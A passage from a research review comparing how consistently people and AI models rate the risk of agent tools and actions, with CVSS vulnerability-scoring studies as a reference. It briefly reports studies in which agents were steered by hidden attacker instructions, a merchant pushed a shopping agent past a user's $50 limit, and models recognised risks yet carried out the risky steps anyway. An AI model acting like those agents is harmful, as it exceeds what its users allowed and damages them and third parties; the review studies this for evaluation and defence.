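|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 29 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 26 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 26 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 65 |
| Held back | 0 | 2 |

Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Almost no tools were left in R1, which affects how often Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval, because by default it asks for tools rated R2 or higher. It would ask before using 85 of these 150 tools under the draft classes and 117 under the reviewed classes.

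Some of the differences came from unclear rules. Suppose the assistant edits a shared record and the system automatically notifies a few colleagues. The scheme's convention is to judge only whether the edit is recoverable and ignore the notification. A reviewer who counts the notification as irreversible will choose a higher class. Other differences concerned who would have to carry out the recovery and whether to allow for it failing.

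The review is useful for finding such gaps, but it can't show how closely two people would agree. Sufi coauthored the scheme, and for 139 of the 148 ratings, an AI system proposed the class and Sufi approved the proposals in batches. AI had also helped draft the registry, so a match may mean only that Sufi accepted a proposal resembling the original draft, and a difference may be between two AI proposals. The AI system made at least one mistake, rating a browser search tool R0 despite an option that lets the tool write a file. Waghmare and Sufi disclose these limitations and report no kappa. They had planned a test with three independent reviewers, but it did not take place.

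### Studies with several human raters

Three studies of agent security come closer to a proper test, though none has people assign risk levels to tools. In *EvoRiskBench* (2026), 20 volunteers with experience in AI or security classified 11 scenarios without seeing the intended answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.904 for the six scenarios about where a risk enters the agent and 0.723 for the five about its effect. The volunteers agreed less about effects even though they had rated those categories as clearer, at 4.51 out of 5 against 4.24. Agreement was high on both, but the researchers had picked the scenarios to represent their categories. The volunteers were also choosing between kinds of risk rather than levels, and two people can agree that an email tool might leak data but disagree about whether that makes it medium-risk or critical.

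In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters independently scored 25 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets agents pay on a user's behalf. In one attack the paper describes, a merchant gets a shopping agent to seek authority to spend up to $80 on a camera, although the user had set a limit of $50. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.802, just above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80. But with so few threats, the interval around the estimate runs from 0.520 to 0.978, and its lower end is well below his minimum of 0.67. The task was also easier in one respect than rating a tool, because the threat catalogue specifies who the attacker is, which part of the system is exposed and what access the attack requires. Someone rating a bare tool has to guess these things.

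*AgentBoundary* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out permitted tasks and still refuse harmful ones. People scored the risk of the tool calls in agents' runs from 0 to 3, and repeated labels were identical 91.5% of the time, compared with only 49.6% for helpfulness. This gap doesn't show that risk is easier to rate, because neither percentage is corrected for chance and most runs may have been safe. Nine of the ten agent configurations scored above 90% for safety before the researchers added any correction. If 95% of the risk labels were zeros, two raters labelling at random in those proportions would match about 90% of the time, and 91.5% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.1. The labels in the human check may have been more evenly mixed, which would make 91.5% a much better result.

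The five-level ratings by Li and colleagues don't show how closely people agree either, because people reviewed only the tools that the AI raters had rated very differently.

### When experts apply different standards

Better instructions would help raters who are guessing at missing facts. They may help less when raters have the same facts but weigh them differently, as three psychiatrists did when they scored AI replies to mental-health messages for Jafari and colleagues. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rubric and comparing practice ratings, but their pooled ICC was only 0.269. They agreed even less on harm, with an ICC of 0.186 for its severity and 0.161 for its likelihood.

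The psychiatrists disagreed more when more was at stake. On the five-point scale, their scores deviated from their average by 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for those that risked punishing behavior related to ADHD. The 0.137-point gap between the suicide and ADHD categories is statistically significant but not large.

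The psychiatrists' ratings of how well a reply acknowledged the limits of AI are the clearest evidence that they were not simply careless. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 96% of the replies that a colleague scored 4. The two used different rules, either of which is easy to apply consistently. The stricter psychiatrist explained in an interview that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient colleague was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

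Jafari and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are irreducible, even with better measurement. That seems too strong for this example. If the rubric had said whether an explicit reminder was necessary, the two psychiatrists could probably have given the same scores, whatever they thought of the rule. They would still disagree about what AI should do, but whoever wrote the rubric would have settled the question for the ratings. Similarly, a company can get more consistent ratings by telling its reviewers whether an automatic notification counts as irreversible, but the quality of those ratings will depend on how good that decision is.

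The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so in practice they hardly separated the two, although the rubric defined them differently. Even the strictest psychiatrist's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, so some of the ICCs for harm may be low because the replies were so similar.

Nobody has tested whether agent tools provoke the same kind of dispute. The registry review contains a hint that they might, since 67 of its 73 differences went in the same direction, while random errors would have gone both ways. But a cautious AI assistant could have produced that pattern just as well as a principled reviewer.

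### Labels from the toolmakers

Instead of using raters, a company could rely on a tool's makers, who know it best. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined how makers use the four MCP annotations. In July 2026 they contacted every server in the official MCP registry that was reachable over the internet, and collected the labels of 98,291 tools from the 4,838 servers that returned any. They didn't run the tools.

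Overall, 61.7% of the tools had all four annotations and 26.0% had none, but one publisher, Pipeworx, strongly affected these figures. It accounted for 45.0% of the tools and had set all four annotations on every one. Among the remaining tools, only 30.3% had all four annotations and 47.2% had none.

| | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
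| Read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Declared destructive, where the label applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The most common combination of labels overall (third row) was Pipeworx's template. A publisher that applies one template to tens of thousands of tools may have labelled them correctly, but the labels aren't evidence that anyone considered each tool individually.

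The share of tools with annotations also depends on which tools researchers sample. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%.

The destructive label is the most relevant to risk, but it is rarely informative. Makers had set it to true or false on 65.8% of all tools, but it has no meaning for a tool that is also labelled read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive label that applied, and makers had set most of those to false. Trofimov and Novikov did not check the labels against the tools' behavior, so the 3.1% of tools declared destructive may be far below the share that can destroy something.

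The labels can be checked only by comparing them with something else, and every available comparison is imperfect. Waghmare and Sufi converted the annotations of 481 tools into their own reversibility classes and compared the results with their registry. The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The class derived from the annotations was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. Thirteen of the differences were unavoidable because no combination of annotations translates into R2.

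For 61 tools, the two sources disagreed about whether the agent would need approval. The annotations would have required approval for 41 tools where the registry did not, and would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the registry required. It is hard to say which source was right, because Sufi's own review moved nearly half of the ratings it covered to a higher class. The 75.5% agreement between the two sources is also less impressive than it looks, because the registry places 62% of its tools in R0, the class for tools that only read, and these are easier to classify.

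Yao and colleagues checked more directly for the most worrying mistake, a dangerous tool labelled as safe. They estimated that 5.4% of the destructive tools their software flagged were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. The estimate rose to at least 10.6% when they included destructive tools the software had missed. Some of these labels may be defensible, since the human reviewers thought the AI coders had been too quick to call actions destructive.

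### When the description is wrong

Most of the people and models in these studies judged a tool at least partly by its description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked how often these descriptions are accurate. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and built a program that uses a language model to compare each description with the code behind it. The program asks the model once whether the two are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of the question affects the answer. If the answers conflict, the model reviews both arguments and decides.

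Shi and colleagues found mismatches between the description and the code in 1,907 tools. That is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description and code to compare. They found at least one mismatch on 35% of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

To check the program, two of the researchers independently examined 400 of its verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 200 tools that the program had called inconsistent, eight were consistent, and of 200 that it had called consistent, five were not. The program had called far more tools consistent than inconsistent, so wrongly calling a tool consistent was probably its more common error overall. If the two error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, about 13% have a mismatch. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the five inconsistent tools that the program missed in the sample.

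Many mismatches have little to do with danger. In the most common kind, at 35.4%, the tool does less than described, such as a search of local and cloud files that covers only local ones. If anything, a rater would tend to overestimate the risk of such a tool. Undisclosed side effects, which account for 24.8% of mismatches, are more serious for a risk rating. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather lookup that also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service.

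About 470 tools, or nearly 3% of those with a usable description, have side effects of this kind. Ten careful raters who read the weather tool's description would probably all call it read-only and low-risk. To catch the mistake, someone would have to read the code or watch what the tool does when it runs.

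## Do AI models rate agent risk more consistently than people?

It is unknown whether AI models rate agent risk more consistently than people, because nobody appears to have compared several models with several people on the same agent tools and the same risk scale. Models often agree closely when they rate the same tools or actions from the same information, and their ratings mostly stay the same when the exercise is repeated. But this agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because models can all make the same mistake, and a change in the information they are given can alter the final risk level even when most of the underlying ratings stay the same.

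### How a model becomes a rater

Researchers who use a language model as a rater write a prompt that explains the scale, gives information about the item and asks for a score in a fixed format. Li and colleagues, for example, gave each model a tool's name and description, told it to consider scope of impact, reversibility and data sensitivity, and accepted only a whole number from 1 to 5. Anthropic also gave Claude the conversation around each tool call, and left the points on the scale undefined so that Claude could consider factors the researchers had not anticipated.

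A researcher can ask one model to rate a tool's risk or combine the answers of a panel of models. A panel corrects mistakes only if its members make different ones. Suppose three models each judge correctly, 90% of the time, whether a tool is high-risk. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the tools. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong about 10% of them, the same as one model alone. Models that learned from similar text and read the same prompt are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes.

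### Three models and one person

Li and colleagues' three AI raters worked through two catalogues of tools, UltraTool and Seal-Tools, with the same rubric.

| | UltraTool (2,032 tools) | Seal-Tools (4,076 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same level | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| One level apart | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.523 | 0.856 |

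The same models' agreement was satisfactory on one catalogue and poor on the other by Krippendorff's guidance. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool descriptions, which are standardized in Seal-Tools and more varied and abstract in UltraTool. They also report higher alphas of 0.707 and 0.901, but these exclude every tool that the models rated two or more levels apart, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the models rate a whole catalogue.

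The researchers settled the ratings of the 777 tools with the widest disagreements, and the models alone labelled the other 87% of tools across the two catalogues. In Seal-Tools, the models' ratings were at least two levels apart for 440 tools, so at least one model must have rated each of these L3 (medium) or higher. Only 72 tools in the whole Seal-Tools catalogue ended up at L3 or above, so the researchers must have placed at least 368 of the 440 disputed tools at L1 or L2.

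To check the final labels, a researcher with expertise in agents rated 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing how they had been labelled. The researcher's ratings matched the labels exactly for 60.0% of the tools and were within one level for 77.3%, with a weighted kappa of 0.362. For the other 34 tools, the two ratings differed by at least two levels. Most of these tools involved access to personal, financial or health data that the description did not specify clearly, and the researcher chose the more cautious level.

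The models seem to have agreed with one another more than their labels agreed with this person's, although alpha and weighted kappa are not directly comparable, and a sample with few high-risk tools tends to lower kappa. We also can't tell from one person's ratings who was right. Still, the direction of the disagreement matters, because a company that relied on the published labels would put fewer safeguards around sensitive data than this reviewer's ratings would warrant.

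### When every model makes the same mistake

A rule-based reference makes it easier to look for shared mistakes. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used a seven-level scale to grade what agents did in a simulated office after reading text with an attacker's instructions hidden in it. The sample contained 188 runs.

| Level | What happened | Runs in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | 94 |
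| L1 | A safeguard blocked the harmful action | 0 |
| L2 | A reversible action affected only the user | 0 |
| L3 | An irreversible action affected only the user | 11 |
| L4 | The effect reached another party or shared data | 79 |
| L5 | The action gave someone new access or powers | 1 |
| L6 | Several harmful actions formed an escalating chain | 3 |

A program assigned the reference levels from a table of each tool's effects and the attacker's stated goal. Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated the runs using the same scale and a log of the agent's tool calls, without seeing the program's answers or labels such as "reversible". Their ratings matched the program's exactly on 86% to 97% of the runs, and agreement among the three models was high (alpha = 0.91).

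All three models nevertheless scored every L6 chain as L4. Three identical wrong answers count as perfect agreement when alpha is calculated. Adding the program as a fourth rater introduced disagreement on the chains, but alpha was still high, at 0.92, because only three of the 188 runs were chains. The chains made up about half of the mistakes by Gemini, the model closest to the reference.

The models' instructions may partly explain the L4 scores, because the prompt specified the "single worst outcome", while L6 depends on how several actions fit together. The scale's example of a chain is an agent that emails data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. But the program's table rates an external email L4 and deleting an email L3, so a careful reader could doubt that the severity increases. Owiredu-Ashley treats the L4 scores as a blind spot of the models and recommends keeping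 the program to detect chains. With only three examples, it is hard to tell whether the problem is a weakness of the models or an unclear rubric, and alpha did not reveal either.

The alpha of 0.91 is higher than the 0.802 that eight people reached when they scored threats to an agent payment standard. But 173 of the 188 runs were either L0 or L4, so the models mostly had to tell harmless runs from ones that affected an outsider. There were almost no runs at the top of the scale and none at L1 or L2, which would require finer judgments.

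The models also differed in strictness. Compared with the program, Claude Opus 4.8 scored runs 0.30 levels higher on average, GPT-5.5 0.20 higher and Gemini only 0.01 higher. Some of the excess arose because the models misclassified ordinary external messages as part of an attack. Owiredu-Ashley prefers scores that are too high to scores that are too low. That is reasonable for a safety check, but a company that used such scores to trigger approvals would face unnecessary interruptions.

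### Nearly a million scores from one model

Anthropic had only Claude's scores for its tool calls, so it could not measure disagreement between raters. It published averages for groups of similar calls. Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If Claude scored every request for medical records one point too high, the average over thousands of requests would also be one point too high.

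Anthropic intends the scores for comparing actions, but even that can be difficult. Calls that built hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as normal software features, averaged 6.0 for risk. Calls that practised stealing credentials and gaining extra privileges, also disguised as normal development, averaged 3.3. Claude may have scored the second group lower because those calls looked like security exercises, but Anthropic believes that many of the key-stealing calls were tests too. Without written criteria for each point on the scale, an outsider can't tell whether the gap reflects a real difference in risk.

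Anthropic couldn't link separate calls into complete sessions, so it couldn't study how individually mild actions added up. It also couldn't see what happened later in a customer's own software, where a person might have reviewed the result before it took effect.

Anthropic manually checked a related classification, Claude's judgments of whether a person was involved in a call, and found one consistent error. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved. A conversation can contain a person's message without that person supervising the agent, for example when the agent is moderating the message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that a person was involved in 73% of calls as an upper limit.

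The main text of the study gives no error rate for this classification or for the risk scores. Anthropic's researchers could not read the customer data behind the scores for privacy reasons, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Those checks are useful, but Claude may make different mistakes on customers' medical or financial systems than on an AI company's internal data.

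### Steady ratings, unsteady levels

Even when models give consistent ratings, a rule that turns those ratings into levels can produce inconsistent results. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentStripes* by rating the maturity of agents, meaning how well their makers have built in safeguards and other sound engineering. Maturity differs from risk, since a well-built agent can still have dangerous capabilities, but many risk schemes use a similar method.

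Naik and colleagues applied their model to 30 public software projects. Three AI judges rated each agent on 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, using a file of up to 90,000 characters of its code and documentation. The judges had to quote evidence, and to abstain if the relevant material might be missing. A capability received the median rating if at least two judges gave an acceptable one. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes". Because nobody ran the agents, no result could exceed two stripes.

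The researchers had new panels repeat the ratings, using the same evidence files in one comparison and files that had mostly changed in another.

| | Same evidence (30 projects) | Changed evidence (22 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for capabilities that both panels rated | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Projects with the same level | 27 | 11 |
| Kappa for the level | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Kappa for whether a panel could rate a capability that sets the level | 0.81 | 0.29 |

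When new panels rated the same evidence, they agreed well with the first panels. This is closer to test-retest than to inter-rater reliability, because nearly all the judges in the first panels were copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the new panels came from the same model family. When the evidence changed, the ratings still agreed, but the levels agreed barely better than chance. The prevalence problem can't explain the low agreement on levels, because only half the projects kept the same level.

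The cut-offs explain this. An agent gets no stripes if any of four basic capabilities, such as having usable instructions for running it, is rated below 1. It gets at most one stripe if any of six safety capabilities, such as requiring approval for consequential actions, is rated below 2. If the judges can't rate one of these capabilities, Naik and colleagues report a range of possible levels and use the lower end as the headline level.

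Suppose two panels give an agent identical ratings on 39 capabilities. The first panel also finds the instructions for running the agent and gives the agent one stripe. The second panel's file cuts off the documentation before those instructions, so its judges abstain. Alpha excludes the capability that only one panel rated, so it is a perfect 1, but the headline level is one stripe for the first panel and zero for the second. In the main assessment, missing material of this kind left the levels of 12 of the 30 projects undetermined.

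Cut-offs can make levels unreliable even when no evidence is missing. A change from 2 to 1 counts as a small disagreement in alpha, but in a safety capability it can lower an agent's level by one. Nine capabilities have such cut-offs. If each rating stayed on the same side of its cut-off 95% of the time, independently of the others, all nine would do so only 63% of the time. Some changes would not affect the level because another capability was already keeping it low, but nine of the projects with one stripe had only one safety rating below its cut-off.

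The cut-offs mattered much more than the weights in the scoring formula. Lowering the safety cut-off from 2 to 1 changed the levels of 13 projects. When Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights and other scoring settings 2,000 times, no variation changed more than one level. They set the cut-offs by their own judgment and have not tested them against actual harm.

The overall alpha also hid weak agreement on some of the capabilities that set the level. Among the three judges in the main panels, alpha was 0.854 across all capabilities but only 0.22 for whether an agent reports its failures and 0.37 for whether it keeps untrusted text separate from instructions. When one judge found that an agent fell short on reporting failures, another judge agreed only about a quarter of the time. The judges agreed much more closely on approval for consequential actions and on isolating the code that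 an agent runs.

The AI judges' safety ratings could change depending on which files someone else chose to show them. For nine projects, the researchers moved files with safety-related names to the front of the evidence. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, compared with six changes between two panels that saw the same files. In 11 of the 23, the judges became able or unable to give a rating. None of the changes altered a level. The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have coped better with the missing files.

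### Recognizing a risk and avoiding it

A model that rates an action as dangerous may still carry it out when acting as an agent. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 328 risky situations in a simulated environment. The researchers asked each model about a short description of the risky action, then about a detailed log of an agent performing it, and then put the model in the agent's place just before the risky step.

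The models recognized the risk in more than 98% of the short descriptions, but in only 60% to 88% of the logs. As agents, they acted safely in just 5% to 26% of the situations. So a model that rates tools well from a catalogue may not rate tool calls well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 88.4% of the risks in the logs and GPT-4 identified 60.4%, so the two must have disagreed in at least 28% of the cases.

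Every situation in the study was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on both recognition tests. The near-perfect knowledge scores therefore don't show that the models could tell a dangerous action from a safe one. The test of behavior was stricter, since an agent passed only if another model gave its actions the highest safety score. These differences between the tests may explain some of the gap between recognizing and avoiding risks, but the gap is large enough that they probably don't explain all of it.

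Most of the models in that study date from 2024. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that the most recent ones committed markedly fewer rule violations in simulated customer service. But even the newer agents often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another, and some performed differently when the same request was reworded. These results concern agents doing tasks, so they don't show that the models' risk ratings vary as much. Rabanser and colleagues also used a model to grade violations as low, medium or high, and they list its reliability as a limitation of their study.

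Tang and colleagues found that a model applied its knowledge of risk better when it had a separate step for doing so. Before each action, a second copy of the model reviewed the agent's proposal, using a short summary of the situation, and sent risky proposals back for revision. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behavior from 18.3% to 79.6%, compared with 55.2% when the agent's prompt only had added safety instructions. A model also graded the outcomes, so part of the improvement could come from the reviewer and grader missing the same risks. For the office assistant, the equivalent would be a separate check of the recipient and attachments before it sends each email.

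## What has scoring software vulnerabilities with CVSS shown about agreement?

Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws since 2005, so it has a much longer record than any scheme for rating agent tools. Raters answer eight multiple-choice questions with written definitions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. But experienced users often disagree about the same flaw, and when two official bodies score the same flaw, their scores differ more than half the time. Much of the disagreement comes from a few hard questions and from missing facts, and some of it doesn't involve a mistake by any rater.

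### From eight answers to one score

A CVSS base score describes how severe a flaw is in general, apart from any one company's systems. In version 3.1, released in 2019, the rater picks a value for each of eight metrics. Each value has a numerical weight, except the values for scope.

| Metric | What it covers | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
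| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much of each the victim loses (three metrics) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

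The eight chosen values together make up the flaw's vector. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, publishes the formula. If the scope is unchanged, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

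A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope has changed, the impact formula is different, low and high privileges have larger weights, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08.

Consider a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account, special conditions or a user's help, and that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. Other raters might answer one or two of the questions differently:

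| Changed answers | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.873 | 3.887 | 9.8 | Critical |
| User interaction required | 5.873 | 2.835 | 8.8 | High |
| User interaction required, local attack vector | 5.873 | 1.835 | 7.8 | High |
| User interaction required, changed scope | 6.048 | 2.835 | 9.6 | Critical |

The bands are the same as in AIVSS, with critical starting at 9.0, high at 7.0 and medium at 4.0. A single answer about user interaction can therefore determine whether a company that fixes critical flaws first gives this one priority.

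The constants in the formula come from expert judgment rather than data on harm. The system's maintainers assigned severity levels to a set of real flaws, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that fitted those levels (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*). To check the result, Mell and colleagues had 12 members of the maintainers' group, all coauthors of the study, compare 66 common vectors in pairs, using their own judgment instead of the formula. The official scores were on average only 0.13 points away from the closest set of scores that fitted the group's pooled ranking.

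Individual maintainers agreed less well. On average, two maintainers disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs and put the vectors in opposite orders on 14.4%. The maintainer whose answers differed most from the others' repeated the whole exercise and contradicted 27.9% of their own earlier comparisons. Because the vectors were already completed, the maintainers could disagree only about how bad each combination was. The formula fixes each combination's score for everyone who uses CVSS, whether or not the pooled opinion behind it is right, but users can still disagree about the eight answers that make up a vector.

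### The questions that divide users

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies that compared people's ratings with NVD's. In 2015, Holm and Afridi reported that 38% of the version 2 ratings by 384 participants differed from NVD's in severity. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues tested 73 students and professionals on version 3.0. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, whose scores also varied widely. Allodi and colleagues left out the scope metric because even the designers of CVSS found its value hard to determine.

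In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, who had used the system for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four of eight flaws from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users said often caused arguments, and took the correct answers from the official documentation.

| Metric | Flaw | Documented answer | Share who chose it |
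|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Google Chrome, malicious download | Network | About 70% |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Local | About 60% |
| Attack vector | Intercepted connection | Network | About 60% |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required | 76% |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required | 58% |
| Scope | Both cross-site scripting flaws | Changed | About 40% |
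| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and a database attack | Unchanged | About 60% |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a specially made link. In the stored kind, the code is already on the page and runs for everyone who opens it, so raters have to decide whether just visiting a page counts as user interaction. According to the documentation, it does, but 42% of participants did not choose that answer.

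Suppose a stored flaw is easy to exploit over the network without an account, and causes some loss of confidentiality and integrity but none of availability. Four raters who agree on all this but each choose a different combination of answers for user interaction and scope will score it 5.4, 6.1, 6.5 and 7.2. The first three scores are medium and the last is high.

The results were worst for the scope metric. About 60% of participants chose "unchanged" for all five flaws, whether or not that was the documented answer. Their scope ratings therefore gave the researchers very little information about the flaws, even though scope can move a score from high to critical.

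For the attack vector, the agreement statistic understates one disagreement. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which, like weighted kappa, gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.75 for the intercepted connection but only 0.33 for Chrome, mainly because most people who rejected "network" for the intercepted connection chose "adjacent network", the next value on the scale. In the CVSS formula, however, "adjacent network" has a weight of 0.62, much closer to the 0.55 for "local" than to the 0.85 for "network", so choosing it instead of "network" can change the score almost as much as choosing "local".

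Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rated two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity band, 27 higher and 24 lower. At least one flaw changed band for 68% of these participants, which is about the share expected if each rating has a 43% chance of changing. When people change their own ratings this often, different people can't agree closely on the same flaws.

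Years of using CVSS didn't predict how many answers people got right, and neither did their own estimate of how well they knew its documentation. People who did better on seven questions about the documentation scored flaws more accurately, as did those who consulted it while rating. But all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. About 30% of the participants had never read the documentation, and 57% misunderstood the availability metric, which covers the operation of a service and not access to its data.

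These results probably overstate disagreement about an average flaw, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics and flaws that people argue about. Participants also worked alone, whereas an average of ten people take part in a CVSS assessment at work. But the researchers avoided the metrics that depend most on knowing the affected software, such as impact and privileges required, and disagreement about those could be just as large. About 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful, partly because it gives companies and their customers a common way to talk about severity.

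### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023, addresses several of these disputes. It drops scope and has raters assess the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. It splits attack complexity into two metrics, one for defenses the attacker has to get around and one for conditions that must already be present. User interaction can now be rated none, passive or active. "Passive" covers most stored cross-site scripting, where the victim only has to visit a page.

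The arguments continued after the new definitions were released. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that the maintainers needed several more meetings to clarify user interaction, and then revised the user guide. The studies by Wunder and Zhang both cover version 3.1, so they can't show whether version 4.0 improved agreement. In a small test in *Beyond the Mandate*, eight raters combined the version 4.0 base metrics with ten agent factors, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time.

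### Two official scores for one flaw

Publicly known flaws receive a standard identifier, called a CVE number, from one of several hundred authorized organizations. Many of these numbering authorities are software companies that number flaws in their own products. Others are research groups or services that pay people for finding flaws. The authority that numbers a flaw can also publish a CVSS score for it, and until 2026 NVD usually added its own score.

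Zhang and colleagues compared the two scores for 43,997 flaws, using data up to January 2025. The scores differed for 26,931 flaws, or 61%. Some differences were systematic. Relative to NVD's scores, software vendors' scores were about 1.2 points higher than those from other kinds of organization, and researchers' scores were about 1.1 points lower.

Two organizations can give the same flaw very different scores. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) includes a flaw that HiddenLayer, a security company, scored 9.9 and NVD scored 5.4. The scores differ because the two answered four of the eight questions differently. HiddenLayer chose "high" for all three kinds of impact and "none" for user interaction. NVD's analysts thought the exposed information did not appear sensitive, found no effect on availability, and noted that a user had to click or open something.

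Zhang and colleagues asked NVD, six numbering authorities and seven other experts why such scores differ. The most common reasons in their 12 examples were descriptions with too little detail and information that only the numbering authority had. A company can examine its own source code, while NVD's analysts often have only a short public description and may assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Raters with the same facts may still disagree because a flaw can allow several attacks, such as a difficult one with devastating effects and an easy one that only interrupts a service. One rater may score the attack with the greatest impact, while another combines features of both.

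A well-known flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated environments called containers, shows how different scores can be defensible. The raters all agreed on six metrics but disagreed on the other two. The scores below follow from their answers.

| Rater | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
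| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Two analysts who had carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

Canonical, Red Hat and SUSE each distribute a version of Linux. Some versions turn on security features by default that make certain attacks harder, so a company can reasonably score a flaw lower in its own product than NVD scores it in general. The two analysts tested the attack on Canonical's version and, like Canonical, rated the attack's complexity as low. They also thought the attacker needed full control inside the container, which none of the organizations had counted as a high privilege.

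The analysts and Red Hat gave the same score but opposite answers to both disputed questions. A study that compared only scores would count this as perfect agreement. The published vectors show that they disagreed about how the attack works, which matters to anyone trying to block it.

Other differences are harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues found that some came from incorrect data in the original submission. They also looked for groups of flaws that the same organization had published with identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products. Of the 159 such groups among Microsoft's flaws, 75 contained different vectors, and NVD's own ratings differed within 62. Companies often reuse standard descriptions, so some of these flaws may really have been different, but no one could tell which differences were real from the published information alone.

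Disagreement appears to have fallen recently. Before February 2025, 48% of numbering authorities typically differed from NVD on at least one metric, compared with 16% from then until March 2026. Descriptions also became more detailed, and the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. However, the 48% and 16% figures count a flaw that only the numbering authority has scored as a case of agreement. When Zhang and colleagues counted only flaws with two scores, the earlier figure was 73% instead of 48%. If NVD scored a smaller share of flaws from February 2025 on, the measured disagreement would have fallen even if nobody's judgment had changed.

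The second scores that revealed the disagreement have since become rarer. NIST (2026) announced that from April 15 NVD would no longer routinely score flaws that their numbering authority had already scored, although users can still request a separate score. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NVD could not keep up even after processing a record of nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025. Most users will now see a single score, with no sign that another competent rater might have chosen a different severity band.

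### Different systems, different questions

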